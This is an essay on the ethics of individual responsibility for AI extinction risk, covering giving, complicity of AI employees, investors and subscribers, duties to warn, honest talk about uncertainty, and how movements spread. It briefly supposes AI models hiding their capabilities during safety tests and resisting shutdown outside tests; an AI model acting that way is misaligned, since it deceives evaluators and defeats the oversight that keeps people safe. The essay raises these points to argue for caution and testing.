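These views agree most that Ruth should make the call, provided it is more likely to help than to harm. Some libertarians would excuse her even from that, because they think nobody has a duty to help anyone. The views disagree about whether she must give the 10%, and those that require it don't require that it go to work on AI risk. Under most of the views, she may remain a pharmacist. Her duties to her children and her sick father also count, since most people think they owe more to their families than to strangers.

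### The taxi at the bridge

Ruth didn't create the danger, so the organiser is asking her for help. People who build advanced AI have a different kind of duty. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

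Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had even more reason to hold back, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from AI, far more is at stake than in the taxi, and the driver at least asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the decision was safe, just as a successful landing wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump.

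The comparison does understate what people might gain from AI. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the delay would raise her chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping would put four people at a 1% risk, which is 0.04 deaths on average, while waiting would add 0.1 deaths on average. The driver should probably jump. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument about AI. He would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, which he calls his Faust parameter, because AI might save humanity from other threats.

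Häggström doesn't say what level of risk he would accept, but thinks the current risk is far above it. He also warns against applying the 2% limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases. He argues that companies should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and that their tests can't show this because a capable model might hide its abilities.

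Even if the gamble were a good one, a company may not have the right to take it on everyone's behalf. In medicine, patients can refuse a risky treatment. Häggström accepts that this rule can't apply directly to AI, because no large project could ever go ahead if each of 8 billion people had a veto. He instead wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Elections in one country would still leave out most of the people at risk.

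The taxi driver had no duty to offer anyone a lift, but once he has passengers he may not gamble with their lives. Most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. Ruth might be allowed to keep $6,000 that could have saved a stranger, but she could never kill a stranger for $6,000. Philosophers disagree about whether avoiding a personal sacrifice can ever justify breaking the duty not to harm, but even those who think it can usually require the sacrifice to be very large. So an AI company can't defend carrying on by saying that stopping would be expensive, even though Ruth can give a similar reason for keeping her savings.

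A rule against imposing any risk would forbid nearly everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that because everyday actions have huge and unforeseeable effects, ordinary rules against doing harm would absurdly require people to do as little as possible. They suggest accepting a demanding duty to help the long-term future instead. A more modest response would be to forbid only serious, foreseeable risks. This would allow Ruth's walk to work but forbid a project that its own leaders think might kill everyone.

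### Developers and their employees

The leaders of AI companies can't claim they don't know about the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophe was between 10% and 25%. Häggström suggests reasons they carry on anyway, including commercial pressure, confidence that they can solve the problems in time, and the belief that someone else would build the technology if they didn't.

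The last of these resembles a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, has strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist, so George could slow the work down by accepting. Consequentialism seems to require him to take the job, and Williams thought this requirement was absurd. Many people who work on safety at AI companies could describe their situation as similar to George's. They think the company will build the technology with or without them, and that they can make it a little safer.

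The argument that it is better for careful people to build AI is sometimes a good one, but it has a poor record when people use it to found companies. As Häggström recounts, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later didn't trust OpenAI. Each group could make this argument, and the result was four competing companies instead of one.

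An employee's duties depend on what she does. An engineer who trains the most powerful models adds directly to the danger and may be hard to replace, while a cook in the company canteen adds nothing directly and is easy to replace. A safety researcher should ask what her work has changed. George's argument may hold in her case if she has delayed a dangerous release or exposed a serious flaw. But if managers have ignored all her warnings, she is mostly helping the company look careful.

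Giving up a high salary is a real sacrifice, but it is a weak excuse for staying if an employee believes her work might kill billions of people and she could earn a good living elsewhere. A junior employee who would lose her visa if she quit has a better excuse. Both could still refuse particular tasks or report what they know without resigning.

### Investors and subscribers

Ruth pays $20 a month for a chatbot, which she uses to draft leaflets for her patients. If she thinks the company that makes it is risking everyone's lives, is she complicit?

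In his influential 2000 account of complicity, Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable, because he intentionally joined in what they did together.

The account clearly covers an engineer who joins a company to help build superintelligence. It also covers an investor who puts $10 million into a new funding round because she wants the company to win the race. She shares its aim, pays for its chips, and may be able to influence its decisions. Ruth's pension fund might own shares in the same company through an index fund, but she is saving for retirement and doesn't intend to take part in the company's work. If the fund buys its shares from other investors, the company receives no money directly, although a higher share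 price makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

Ruth doesn't seem complicit on Kutz's account, since she wants clear leaflets and would be delighted if the company gave up on superintelligence and kept the chatbot. Katz similarly finds it hard to see a purchase as joining a group's action. But Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to everyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they contribute causally. That could include Ruth, who knows that her money goes to a company whose work she considers dangerous. Learning about the risk would then give her a reason to cancel that a neighbour who has never heard of it lacks.

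But paying a company may not count as participating in everything it does. A shopkeeper who sells sandwiches to the company's engineers also knows where the money comes from, and few people would call him complicit in the race to superintelligence.

The inefficacy objection applies here too, since losing one subscriber would hardly affect the company. Katz replies that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong without making a difference to it. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* also argues that people share responsibility only for what they help cause, but that this can include harms that would have happened without them. If ten people push a car over a cliff when six would have been enough, it seems wrong to say that none of them helped. But these arguments don't show how strong Ruth's reason to cancel is.

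As a rough calculation, suppose AI companies spend $10 trillion over the next 20 years and that this spending creates all of Ruth's 10% risk. It then causes 800 million deaths in expectation, or one for every $12,500. Ruth's $240 a year would account for about a fiftieth of a death, which is far too much harm to accept for nicer leaflets.

This is an average, but her own effect is probably much smaller. Investors are betting on profits far larger than today's subscriptions and would probably replace most of the missing money. If each dollar from Ruth raises spending on dangerous work by only one cent, her subscription causes about one five-thousandth of a death a year. She could save as many lives by giving $1 a year to the mosquito-net charity, and the chatbot might do more good than that by helping a patient understand a dangerous drug interaction. A donation wouldn't excuse a serious wrong,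 as Riedener's speeding driver shows, but the comparison suggests how little is at stake in her subscription. She has some reason to cancel, and more if a less reckless company sells something just as good. She has a much stronger reason not to invest in a new funding round for the company or work there.

### Lawyers, clinicians and governments

Some people may owe more because of their profession. Bliss interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. Many of these advocates see themselves as acting for future generations, who can't instruct a lawyer, complain about her or dismiss her. A lawyer could easily mistake her own opinions for theirs. This is less of a problem when the danger is close, because she can ask living people what they want. Legal training makes her unusually useful for drafting treaties and laws,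 but it doesn't oblige her to take on this cause rather than defend tenants from eviction.

In *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?*, Kellis (2025) says that no profession has adopted a duty to prevent human extinction and proposes that medicine be the first. He argues that extinction would harm every patient and can't be cured, so it has to be prevented. He adds that health workers already understand biology and know how to work in teams. He wants all of them to have some training in extinction medicine and many doctors to make it their second specialty.

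Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, argue that the values many clinicians express each day in treating individual patients already support this work. The American Medical Association's website quotes a broader statement of the profession's responsibilities: "Humanity is our patient." There is also a precedent in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which argued that doctors had a duty to prevent a global catastrophe. Kellis, in *Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), credits the group's Nobel Prize-winning campaign with helping to halt the Cold War arms race.

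Those doctors could explain with authority what a nuclear explosion does to people and why no hospital could cope. Ruth knows nothing comparable about superintelligence. Her training is more relevant to a narrower danger Kellis mentions, that AI could help people make deadlier chemical and biological weapons. A pharmacist might notice an odd order for chemicals, or explain to a politician which drugs a hospital would run out of first. Her profession gives her a reason to do these things that an accountant doesn't have, but it is a weaker reason to leave patients who need her now.

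Governments have the strongest special duty, because they can make companies stop. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal obligation to regulate AI's existential risk. It combines states' duty to protect life under human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm.

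Druzin and colleagues conclude from several rulings that governments must assess the risks of AI and pass laws to control them, which in other dangerous industries has meant licensing and supervision. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near their homes. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, so the danger need not be immediate. A state can also be responsible for harm that its companies cause abroad. Private companies have no such duty under human rights law, so the obligation to restrain them falls on states.

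Courts might not accept this argument about what the law implies. Judges know that waste sites can explode and reservoirs can flood, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Lawyers also disagree about how much legal force the precautionary principle has. The moral case doesn't depend on how a court would rule. A government that lets a company put its citizens at serious risk is like a police officer who watches the taxi driver speed towards the open bridge and does nothing. Even a clear legal duty would let each state choose its own methods, and a government could claim to have met it by setting up a licensing office that approves every application.

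## Whether there is a duty to warn and persuade others

Talking to people about the risk is a far smaller sacrifice for Ruth than giving away $6,000 or changing careers, so the limits on sacrifice do little to excuse her from it. But she also takes up her listeners' time, may frighten them, and may lead them to give up money or a job.

### Answering, warning, arguing and recruiting

If Anna asks her sister Ruth whether AI is dangerous, and Ruth says she thinks there is a 10% chance that it ends humanity within 20 years, Ruth is answering a question. If Ruth raises the subject herself because she thinks Anna doesn't know about the danger, she is warning her. If Anna calls it nonsense and Ruth tries to change her mind, Ruth is arguing. If Ruth asks Anna to come to a march, she is recruiting.

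Ruth has a duty to answer honestly, so she can't say "not really" to avoid seeming odd. This is the ordinary duty not to lie, and it would apply even if she thought AI was harmless. She may still decline to discuss the subject, for instance when a patient asks while six others are waiting for their prescriptions.

A person may normally argue with someone who is willing to listen, but seldom has a duty to, because other adults can read about AI for themselves. Ruth would have a stronger reason to argue with Anna if Anna were a legislator about to vote on an AI bill, or had just accepted a job training the largest models.

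Recruiting requires more evidence than warning does. To warn Anna, Ruth needs good reason to think the danger is real, but to ask Anna to spend her Saturday at a march, she also needs good reason to think the march will help. It would be wrong for Ruth to recruit Anna for a campaign that Ruth privately considers hopeless, or not to tell her that the last blockade ended in arrests. She also shouldn't recruit patients at the pharmacy counter, since they depend on her for their medicine and may find it hard to refuse.

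### The smell of smoke

Whether Ruth has to warn people is less clear. A hotel guest who smells smoke at night plainly ought to wake the others. If Ruth thinks AI might kill everyone, she seems to be in the same position.

The law requires warnings less often than most people would expect. In English-speaking countries, courts generally impose no duty to help a stranger in danger. Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders’ Duty to Warn*, discusses a famous exception from California, in which a court held that a psychologist had a duty to warn a person whom his patient might harm. She thinks courts since then have implicitly considered four things: whether the bystander has the expertise to recognise the danger, how certain the information is, how burdensome a warning would be compared with the harm it could prevent, and whether the bystander has some special position or power. Bachar would drop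 the need for expertise, but she would require credible information that isn't public, and would exclude gossip and rumour.

Ruth could give a warning with little effort, but she has no expertise or special position, and anyone can read what she has read. An engineer who has seen her company conceal a failed safety test is much closer to Bachar's informed bystander. Bachar is mainly concerned with legal duties, though, and accepts that people may have a moral duty to warn even where the law shouldn't force them to. She also notes that warnings always concern uncertain harms, unlike the danger to someone who is already drowning, so Ruth's 90% chance of being wrong about the catastrophe doesn't by itself excuse her from giving one.

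The requirement that the information isn't public also matters morally, because a warning does most good to people who have no other way of finding out. In one of Bachar's cases, a Wyoming court found that a cinema should have told its customers about a flood notice given during the film. Anna, by contrast, has probably seen headlines about AI and extinction, and may have decided that they were silly. The philosopher Leaman (2006) doubts that people have a duty to tell a smoker that smoking is bad for him, and thinks others need "moral space" to take their own risks. This argument applies less well to AI, because a smoker mainly endangers himself, while nobody can accept the risk of extinction only on her own behalf. Even so, telling Anna what she already knows isn't much of a warning, and Ruth can find out what she knows by asking whether she has heard the argument.

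The hotel guest would also have less reason to wake everyone if a firefighter told her it was only burnt toast. Some AI experts are warning of danger, while others are unconcerned. Ruth can still pass on the warning, but she should say that the experts disagree.

The believer might also be wrong. A false fire alarm in a hotel leaves the guests in the cold for half an hour, so a 10% chance of fire easily justifies sounding it. Telling an anxious 15-year-old nephew that he may not live to be 35 could do him real harm, and there is very little he can do about the risk. Unlike the hotel guests, who can leave the building, people warned about AI can protect themselves only by getting governments or companies to change course. Warning people about AI is therefore hard to separate from recruiting them, unless they want the information for another reason, such as deciding how much to save for old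 age.

So Ruth probably has a modest duty to tell people close to her who haven't heard about the danger and could cope with the news. If ControlAI is right that most politicians don't know about it, she probably has a stronger duty to tell her representative. She doesn't have to keep telling people once they know.

### Soares and the case for plain speech

If Ruth does speak up, she has to decide how blunt to be. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks most people who worry about AI are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he complains that people who fear superintelligence often talk about a milder danger, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect it to be better received.

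Soares thinks it is a serious mistake to raise a milder concern instead of extinction. The milder concern often isn't more acceptable, and discussing it takes time away from the real one. It can also confuse listeners or make them suspect that the speaker is hiding something. People who agree about extinction may disagree about the milder issue, so raising it can turn allies into opponents. Soares suspects that speakers mistake their own embarrassment for evidence of how an audience will react. Listeners notice that embarrassment and then treat the idea as shameful too.

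Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cites the response to his book. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time.

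This is decent evidence that a blunt speaker won't be ridiculed, but weaker evidence that bluntness changes laws. Soares admits that most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet do so in public.

Soares's legislative example, California's SB 1047, is even harder to interpret. The bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares noticed that senior Republicans were attacking AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and concluded that they hadn't heard the message about extinction. He concedes that the episode fits both views. He also recalls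 thinking at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he warns that this may be hindsight.

Soares judges courage by what people say rather than by their tone. He asks that the speaker name the main problem as she sees it, but she doesn't have to cause as much alarm as she can. He is happy for her to tell a senator politely that he doesn't have to agree, and to offer to work with him on other things in the meantime.

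Critics who replied to the essay mostly accepted that people shouldn't act ashamed of their views. One objected to Soares's advice to present the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. The critic tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's things. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious or be condescending about it.

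Another critic, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at about 25%, said he couldn't honestly announce that the whole thing was ridiculous and should stop. He compared this to Iranian leftists confidently saying the same about the Shah's regime. They had a point, but it was a poor slogan because so much depended on how the regime ended. He would want to say what kind of stop he had in mind. This objection applies with more force to Ruth, who thinks humanity will probably survive. If she told Anna that AI was going to kill everyone, she would sound like Soares but misreport her own view. To speak plainly, she would have to say that there is a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone and that she finds it outrageous for companies to take that risk.

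### Speaking to each audience in its own terms

The usual alternative to Soares's approach is to find out what listeners care about and start there. A farmer may care about the water a data centre uses, a general about losing control of weapons, and a parent about what chatbots do to children. One of Soares's critics thought it obviously false that speakers should always ignore their audience and describe the issue as they themselves see it. Circumstances also matter. Another commenter, whose report was mostly written in 2023, remembers fierce resistance to printing words like "extinction" in it, but thinks that by 2025 honesty no longer got in the way of success.

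Ruth can honestly choose which of her reasons to mention first, as long as she really holds them. If she worries about the local river, she can tell the farmer so, and add that she worries even more about extinction. If she doesn't care about the river but uses it to win his support for a ban on superintelligence, she would be deceiving him, even if everything she told him about the water was true. He would have good grounds to feel cheated when he found out.

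MIRI tells readers that a large coalition is likely to be more useful than a small, passionate one. It says politicians will probably need support from both parties and from other countries, and that a partisan fight would be very bad. It also asks readers to put candour ahead of winning every argument, and suggests that a podcast heard by hundreds may be a better use of time than a private conversation.

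The advice about parties is especially sound for anyone who wants a treaty, because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one, and neither party usually has that many. It also gives Soares some unexpected support, because a conservative who likes data centres and dislikes regulation might join a campaign that talks only about extinction but would probably leave one that also asked him to support a tax on technology companies. Irreplaceable's approach depends on a broader programme attracting more people than it repels. Both could be right about different audiences, but the same person can't easily tell conservatives that the cause has nothing to do with economics and tell trade unionists that it is all about jobs, because someone will notice the contradiction.

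### Saying how sure you are

In autumn 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, public health experts and technology experts estimated the chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently among people within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. The technology experts gave higher figures, probably because they had seen how worried the public health experts were and assumed that the chance must be high. But the public health experts were worried about a 10% chance because they expected the virus to kill 15% of those infected.

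Ruth could easily mislead Anna in the same way. Ruth is upset and talks about the end of humanity, so Anna may guess that she means a 70% chance. If AI hasn't killed anyone's family by 2046, Anna will conclude that her sister was an alarmist, although Ruth had always expected people to survive.

Words such as "serious" and "likely" don't solve this. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of them, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A number is better if it comes with a clear description of the event, since "a 10% chance of an AI disaster" might refer to a stock market crash.

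People who overstate their certainty also damage the credibility of others who give warnings. In January 2015, New York closed its roads and public transport after forecasts of up to three feet of snow, but less than a foot fell. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, the radio host Rush Limbaugh used the mistake to mock climate models, and the head of the National Weather Service said the agency needed to communicate uncertainty better.

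Leaving out whatever is uncertain can also mislead people. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014) discusses a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change whose projections of sea-level rise were incomplete because scientists were unsure how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might break up, so some readers may have underestimated the danger. The paper proposes five principles for scientists: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and a statement of how uncertain those conclusions are. By these standards, a politician who leaves extinction out of a speech about AI because nobody can say exactly how likely it is also misinforms the public.

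Ruth isn't a scientist, but she can meet most of these standards in four sentences. She could say, "I think there is about a one in ten chance that AI ends humanity within 20 years. The median researcher in the best-known survey said 5%, and some experts think the danger is close to zero. I'm a pharmacist, and I got my figure from reading. I could be badly wrong in either direction."

This would also make her more careful about appealing to authority. Soares suggests asking people who dismiss the risk what they know that the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies worried about it don't. A commenter objected that other eminent people aren't worried, and that listeners can spot cherry-picking. Another replied that when experts disagree about whether something is dangerous, it is reasonable to conclude that it might be. That seems right, but many campaigners make a much stronger claim than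 "it might be dangerous."

### A belief that asks people to pass it on

Suppose Ruth persuades Anna that AI is an existential risk. Anna now has as much reason to talk to others as Ruth did, so if Ruth had a duty to convert people, Anna does too, and so does everyone Anna converts. In *Viruses of the Mind*, Richard Dawkins compares ideas that spread like this to computer viruses, which can spread without doing anything useful. Similarly, a belief that comes with a duty to pass it on can spread even if it is false.

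When a belief gives people a reason to spread it, as the belief that AI is an existential risk does, the number of believers is a poor guide to whether it is true. If ten friends tell Anna that AI could kill everyone, and all ten heard it from Ruth, Anna has only one person's judgment to go on. This isn't evidence that the belief is false, since "There's a fire, tell everyone on your floor" and good advice about washing hands also give people a reason to pass them on.

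The duty should also weaken as the belief passes from person to person. Ruth spent months reading, whereas Anna has only had a conversation over dinner. If a colleague asks Anna for her evidence, she can honestly say that her sister has looked into it and is worried. That may be enough to justify passing on a warning, but she should do some reading of her own before she argues confidently or asks for money. If a movement sends new members out to recruit before they have had time to think, they will be trying to persuade others of a belief they haven't examined themselves.

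Recruiting supporters does good only if some of them do more than recruit. If each person had to convert two others, the chain would need more than the 8 billion people now alive by the 32nd round, so someone has to act directly long before then. Suppose each supporter does direct good worth *v*, by writing to politicians or giving money, and also brings in an average of *r* new supporters who would not otherwise have joined. If *r* is less than 1, the total good that follows from one supporter is *v*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), or *v*/(1 − *r*). Recruiting therefore doubles the good a supporter does directly when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9, but the total is still zero if *v* is zero.

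A change in public opinion can itself do some good, because politicians respond to what voters think. MIRI relies on this, though it accepts that raising awareness "can't save the world on its own". A million people who believe that AI is dangerous may move a government slightly if they tell pollsters, but they will achieve nothing if they only tell one another.

### Who can claim the $10,000

Recruiting looks very powerful if Ruth counts everything her recruits do. Suppose she persuades ten people to give $1,000 each to a campaign, and none of them would have given anything otherwise. Without Ruth, the campaign would have $10,000 less, so she can truthfully claim a difference of $10,000. But each donor can also truthfully claim a difference of $1,000. If the campaign adds these claims together, it reports $20,000 when it has received $10,000. At the hopeful price of $125 a life, it would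 claim to have saved 160 lives instead of 80.

Both claims are true, but they can't be added, because each is true only given what the other people did. One way to divide the credit, which economists call the Shapley value, gives half of each $1,000 to Ruth and half to the donor, since neither would have produced it alone. Ruth then gets credit for $5,000 and each donor for $500, which adds up to $10,000.

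Dividing the credit is more useful for annual reports than for making decisions. Even if Ruth could spend the same weekend earning $6,000 to donate, she should recruit the ten donors, because the campaign would end up with more money, although her share of the credit would be smaller. But when several people's decisions depend on one another, each can be misled by looking only at the difference she makes herself. Suppose one group spends $6,000 on a speaking tour and another spends $6,000 following up with the people who came. Together they raise $10,000, and they would have raised nothing if either group had not taken part. Each group can claim that its $6,000 brought in $10,000, but they spent $12,000 between them, so the movement lost $2,000.

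Ruth also has to ask what her recruits would have done without her. If two of the ten would have given to the AI campaign anyway and four would have given the same amount to mosquito nets, only $4,000 is new charitable giving. Another $4,000 has moved from nets to AI, which is a gain only to the extent that the AI campaign does more good. An article from the Center for Global Development argues that society gains almost nothing when money shifts between equally capable organisations. If a recruit would have joined on her own two years later, Ruth should count only two years of her donations.

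Recruiting donors can sometimes replace Ruth's own giving. She earns about $29 an hour, so three extra hours at the pharmacy would bring in $87 before tax. If an evening of talking to friends gives her a one in ten chance of finding someone who will give $1,000 that would otherwise have done no good, the evening is worth $100 on average, slightly more than her donated wages. If the chance is one in twenty, the evening is worth $50, and she should work the extra hours and donate her wages instead.

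But Ruth can't tell her recruits that they have a duty to give while claiming that she has met her own by recruiting them. Each of them could make the same claim and look for ten donors instead of giving. A division of labour is fair if everyone can see it. A campaign can pay a fundraiser who gives nothing herself, as long as other people are giving and someone is using the money to change policy. If Ruth can afford to give and thinks that people in her position must, she should give as well as recruit.

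### What someone who doubts the risk owes others

Ruth's colleague Maya has read much of the same material and puts the risk at 0.1%. She has no duty to tell anyone that AI will probably kill them, because she doesn't believe it. If Ruth asks for her opinion, Maya owes her an honest answer, as Ruth owed Anna, including how sure she is. She shouldn't pretend to agree to avoid an argument, because if all the doubters do that, Ruth will overestimate how many people agree with her.

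Maya also shouldn't dismiss the danger because it is unpleasant to think about. Weber (2024) argues in *An argument for moral evidentialism* that people are morally obliged, with a few specific exceptions, to base their beliefs on evidence alone. *Moral philosophy's moral risk* (2020) notes that commonsense morality also includes duties to consider some ideas seriously and to express some of them. If Maya thinks Ruth's campaign will frighten teenagers or take money from malaria charities, she may have as good a reason to say so as Ruth has to warn people.

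Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, says that not believing in the danger is "one thing" and reserves his anger for people who agree that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone but want to build it anyway. Maya is not one of them. But even a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so she has good reason to support cheap precautions, such as independent tests of new models.

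Doubters can also help to find out who is right. In *The ethics of uncertainty*, Tannert, Elvers and Jandrig (2007) argue that possible dangers make research a moral duty. That duty falls mainly on governments and companies, which can pay for the work. Maya can contribute on a smaller scale by telling Ruth what would change her own mind, and by taking it seriously if it happens. One example might be an AI system that, outside a test, resists its developers' attempts to shut it down. Ruth should also be able to name something that would lower her 10%.

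## How the mobilisation spreads

Mobilisation is how people who share a concern come to act on it together. Conversations like Ruth's with Anna are part of it, but they don't explain why AI researchers warned about extinction for years and got little notice until September 2026, when one resignation post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Sociologists who study riots, revolutions and civil rights campaigns have described several ways this can happen. Their work can help Ruth judge what effect her own example might have, and how impressed she should be that so many people now seem to agree with her.

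### Waiting for others to go first

Suppose Ruth would join a march only if at least 20 other people from her town were going. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), called this number a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

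If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second. The other 99 people are the same in both squares, but a newspaper would probably report that radicals rioted in the first and that a lone troublemaker broke a window in the second while respectable people looked on.

Larger crowds can be just as sensitive. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, where *x* is a share of the crowd, participation stops growing at the first point where *F*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up taking part if the standard deviation is 12, but almost everyone does if it is 13. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people who will act early, and they bring in almost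 everyone else.

So a movement can grow suddenly although hardly anyone has changed their mind, or stay tiny although many people are nearly ready to join. Ruth might also add more than one person to the movement by going. In Granovetter's first crowd, the person with a threshold of 1 brings in 98 others. But Ruth can have this effect only if other people see her go and some of them are waiting for about one more person.

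Researchers can rarely measure thresholds in advance, which is a weakness of the model. After a march, anyone can explain any turnout, large or small, by how favourable the thresholds were. MIRI's pledge is a partial exception, because everyone who signs it reveals that 100,000 others would be enough for them to join.

### Why marching spreads more slowly than signing

If a colleague mentions a petition, Ruth can sign it straight away, and hearing about it from a second colleague adds little. Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that costly, risky or unfamiliar behaviour spreads differently, because people want to see several others do it first. If one of Ruth's friends marches against AI, she may think he is eccentric. If three of them do, marching starts to seem normal for people like her, and she will have friends to go with.

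Centola tested part of this idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He put 1,528 people into artificial online networks and told each person when one of their assigned "health buddies" joined a health forum. Everyone had the same number of buddies across the two types of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often linked to one another, so people tended to hear from several of them. In the other networks, the links were random. About 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones, even though random links are better at carrying news to distant people.

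Joining a forum involves almost no effort or risk, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about marches. Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) studied people who faced real danger. In the Freedom Summer of 1964, hundreds of mostly white students from northern universities went to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers just as the project was starting. McAdam found the application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239 who had applied but withdrew.

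Those who went believed in the cause about as strongly as those who did not, but they belonged to more political organisations, had more experience of activism and, above all, had more close ties to other volunteers. They had listed these ties on their forms before anyone travelled, so the ties did not result from the trip. But McAdam couldn't assign friends at random, and people with activist friends may differ from others in ways the forms didn't record.

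If the same is true of AI, introducing Ruth to three people who are going to a march would do more to get her there than raising her estimate from 10% to 20%. She has done her reading alone and, like many applicants who withdrew, she is sincerely convinced but has no close friends who expect to see her there.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran offers a different explanation for sudden change. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people misreport what they want or believe because they would lose friends, work or safety by being honest. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against what they would lose by speaking out. As more people speak out, the others have less to lose, and those who have long felt the same way join in. A small event can then lead many people to express an opinion they already held.

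His main example is the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989. Many people had disliked their governments for years, but they saw only obedient neighbours and assumed their own dislike was unusual. In a survey a few months later, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. They couldn't have predicted it from their own discontent, because they didn't know how many others felt the same way.

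Something similar could happen in Ruth's pharmacy. Suppose six pharmacists, including Ruth, are each privately worried about AI and expect the others to laugh. Ruth mentions her worry at lunch, and within ten minutes all six have admitted to it. She has only made it easier for the other five to talk, but an outsider would think she had converted them.

In Kuran's account, people may also hide their views after a movement succeeds. Once the revolutions had succeeded, people who had been comfortable under communism had reason to claim that they had always opposed it. Similarly, if fear of AI became fashionable at the pharmacy, a seventh colleague who thought it was nonsense might pretend to agree. A sudden rise in agreement can therefore include people who had been hiding their fear as well as people who are now feigning it. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand,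 ideally from answers they gave in private.

### Moral and emotional words

A message's wording may also affect how far it spreads. William Brady and colleagues, in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), analysed more than 560,000 Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets.

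*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn, 2021) found that Brady's model predicted new data no better than a deliberately silly one that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Jay Van Bavel then ran a new study and combined the available results, which covered nearly five million posts. They still found an effect, but a smaller one, of a little over 10% for each word.

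None of this shows that adding a moral word to a post makes people share it. Writers use such words most when something outrageous has happened, and people might have shared the news anyway. The effect is also too small to explain why the most widely read warnings about AI reached thousands of times as many people as an ordinary researcher's post. Even if each moral word increased sharing by 20%, ten of them would multiply it by only about six.

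### From one sentence to a march on Downing Street

The campaign against superintelligence has given people several chances to go public together. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did some of the field's most respected scientists. In the introduction, the Center explained that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them. This is almost exactly Kuran's mechanism. The introduction is good evidence of what the organisers intended, but it doesn't show how many people spoke up because of the statement.

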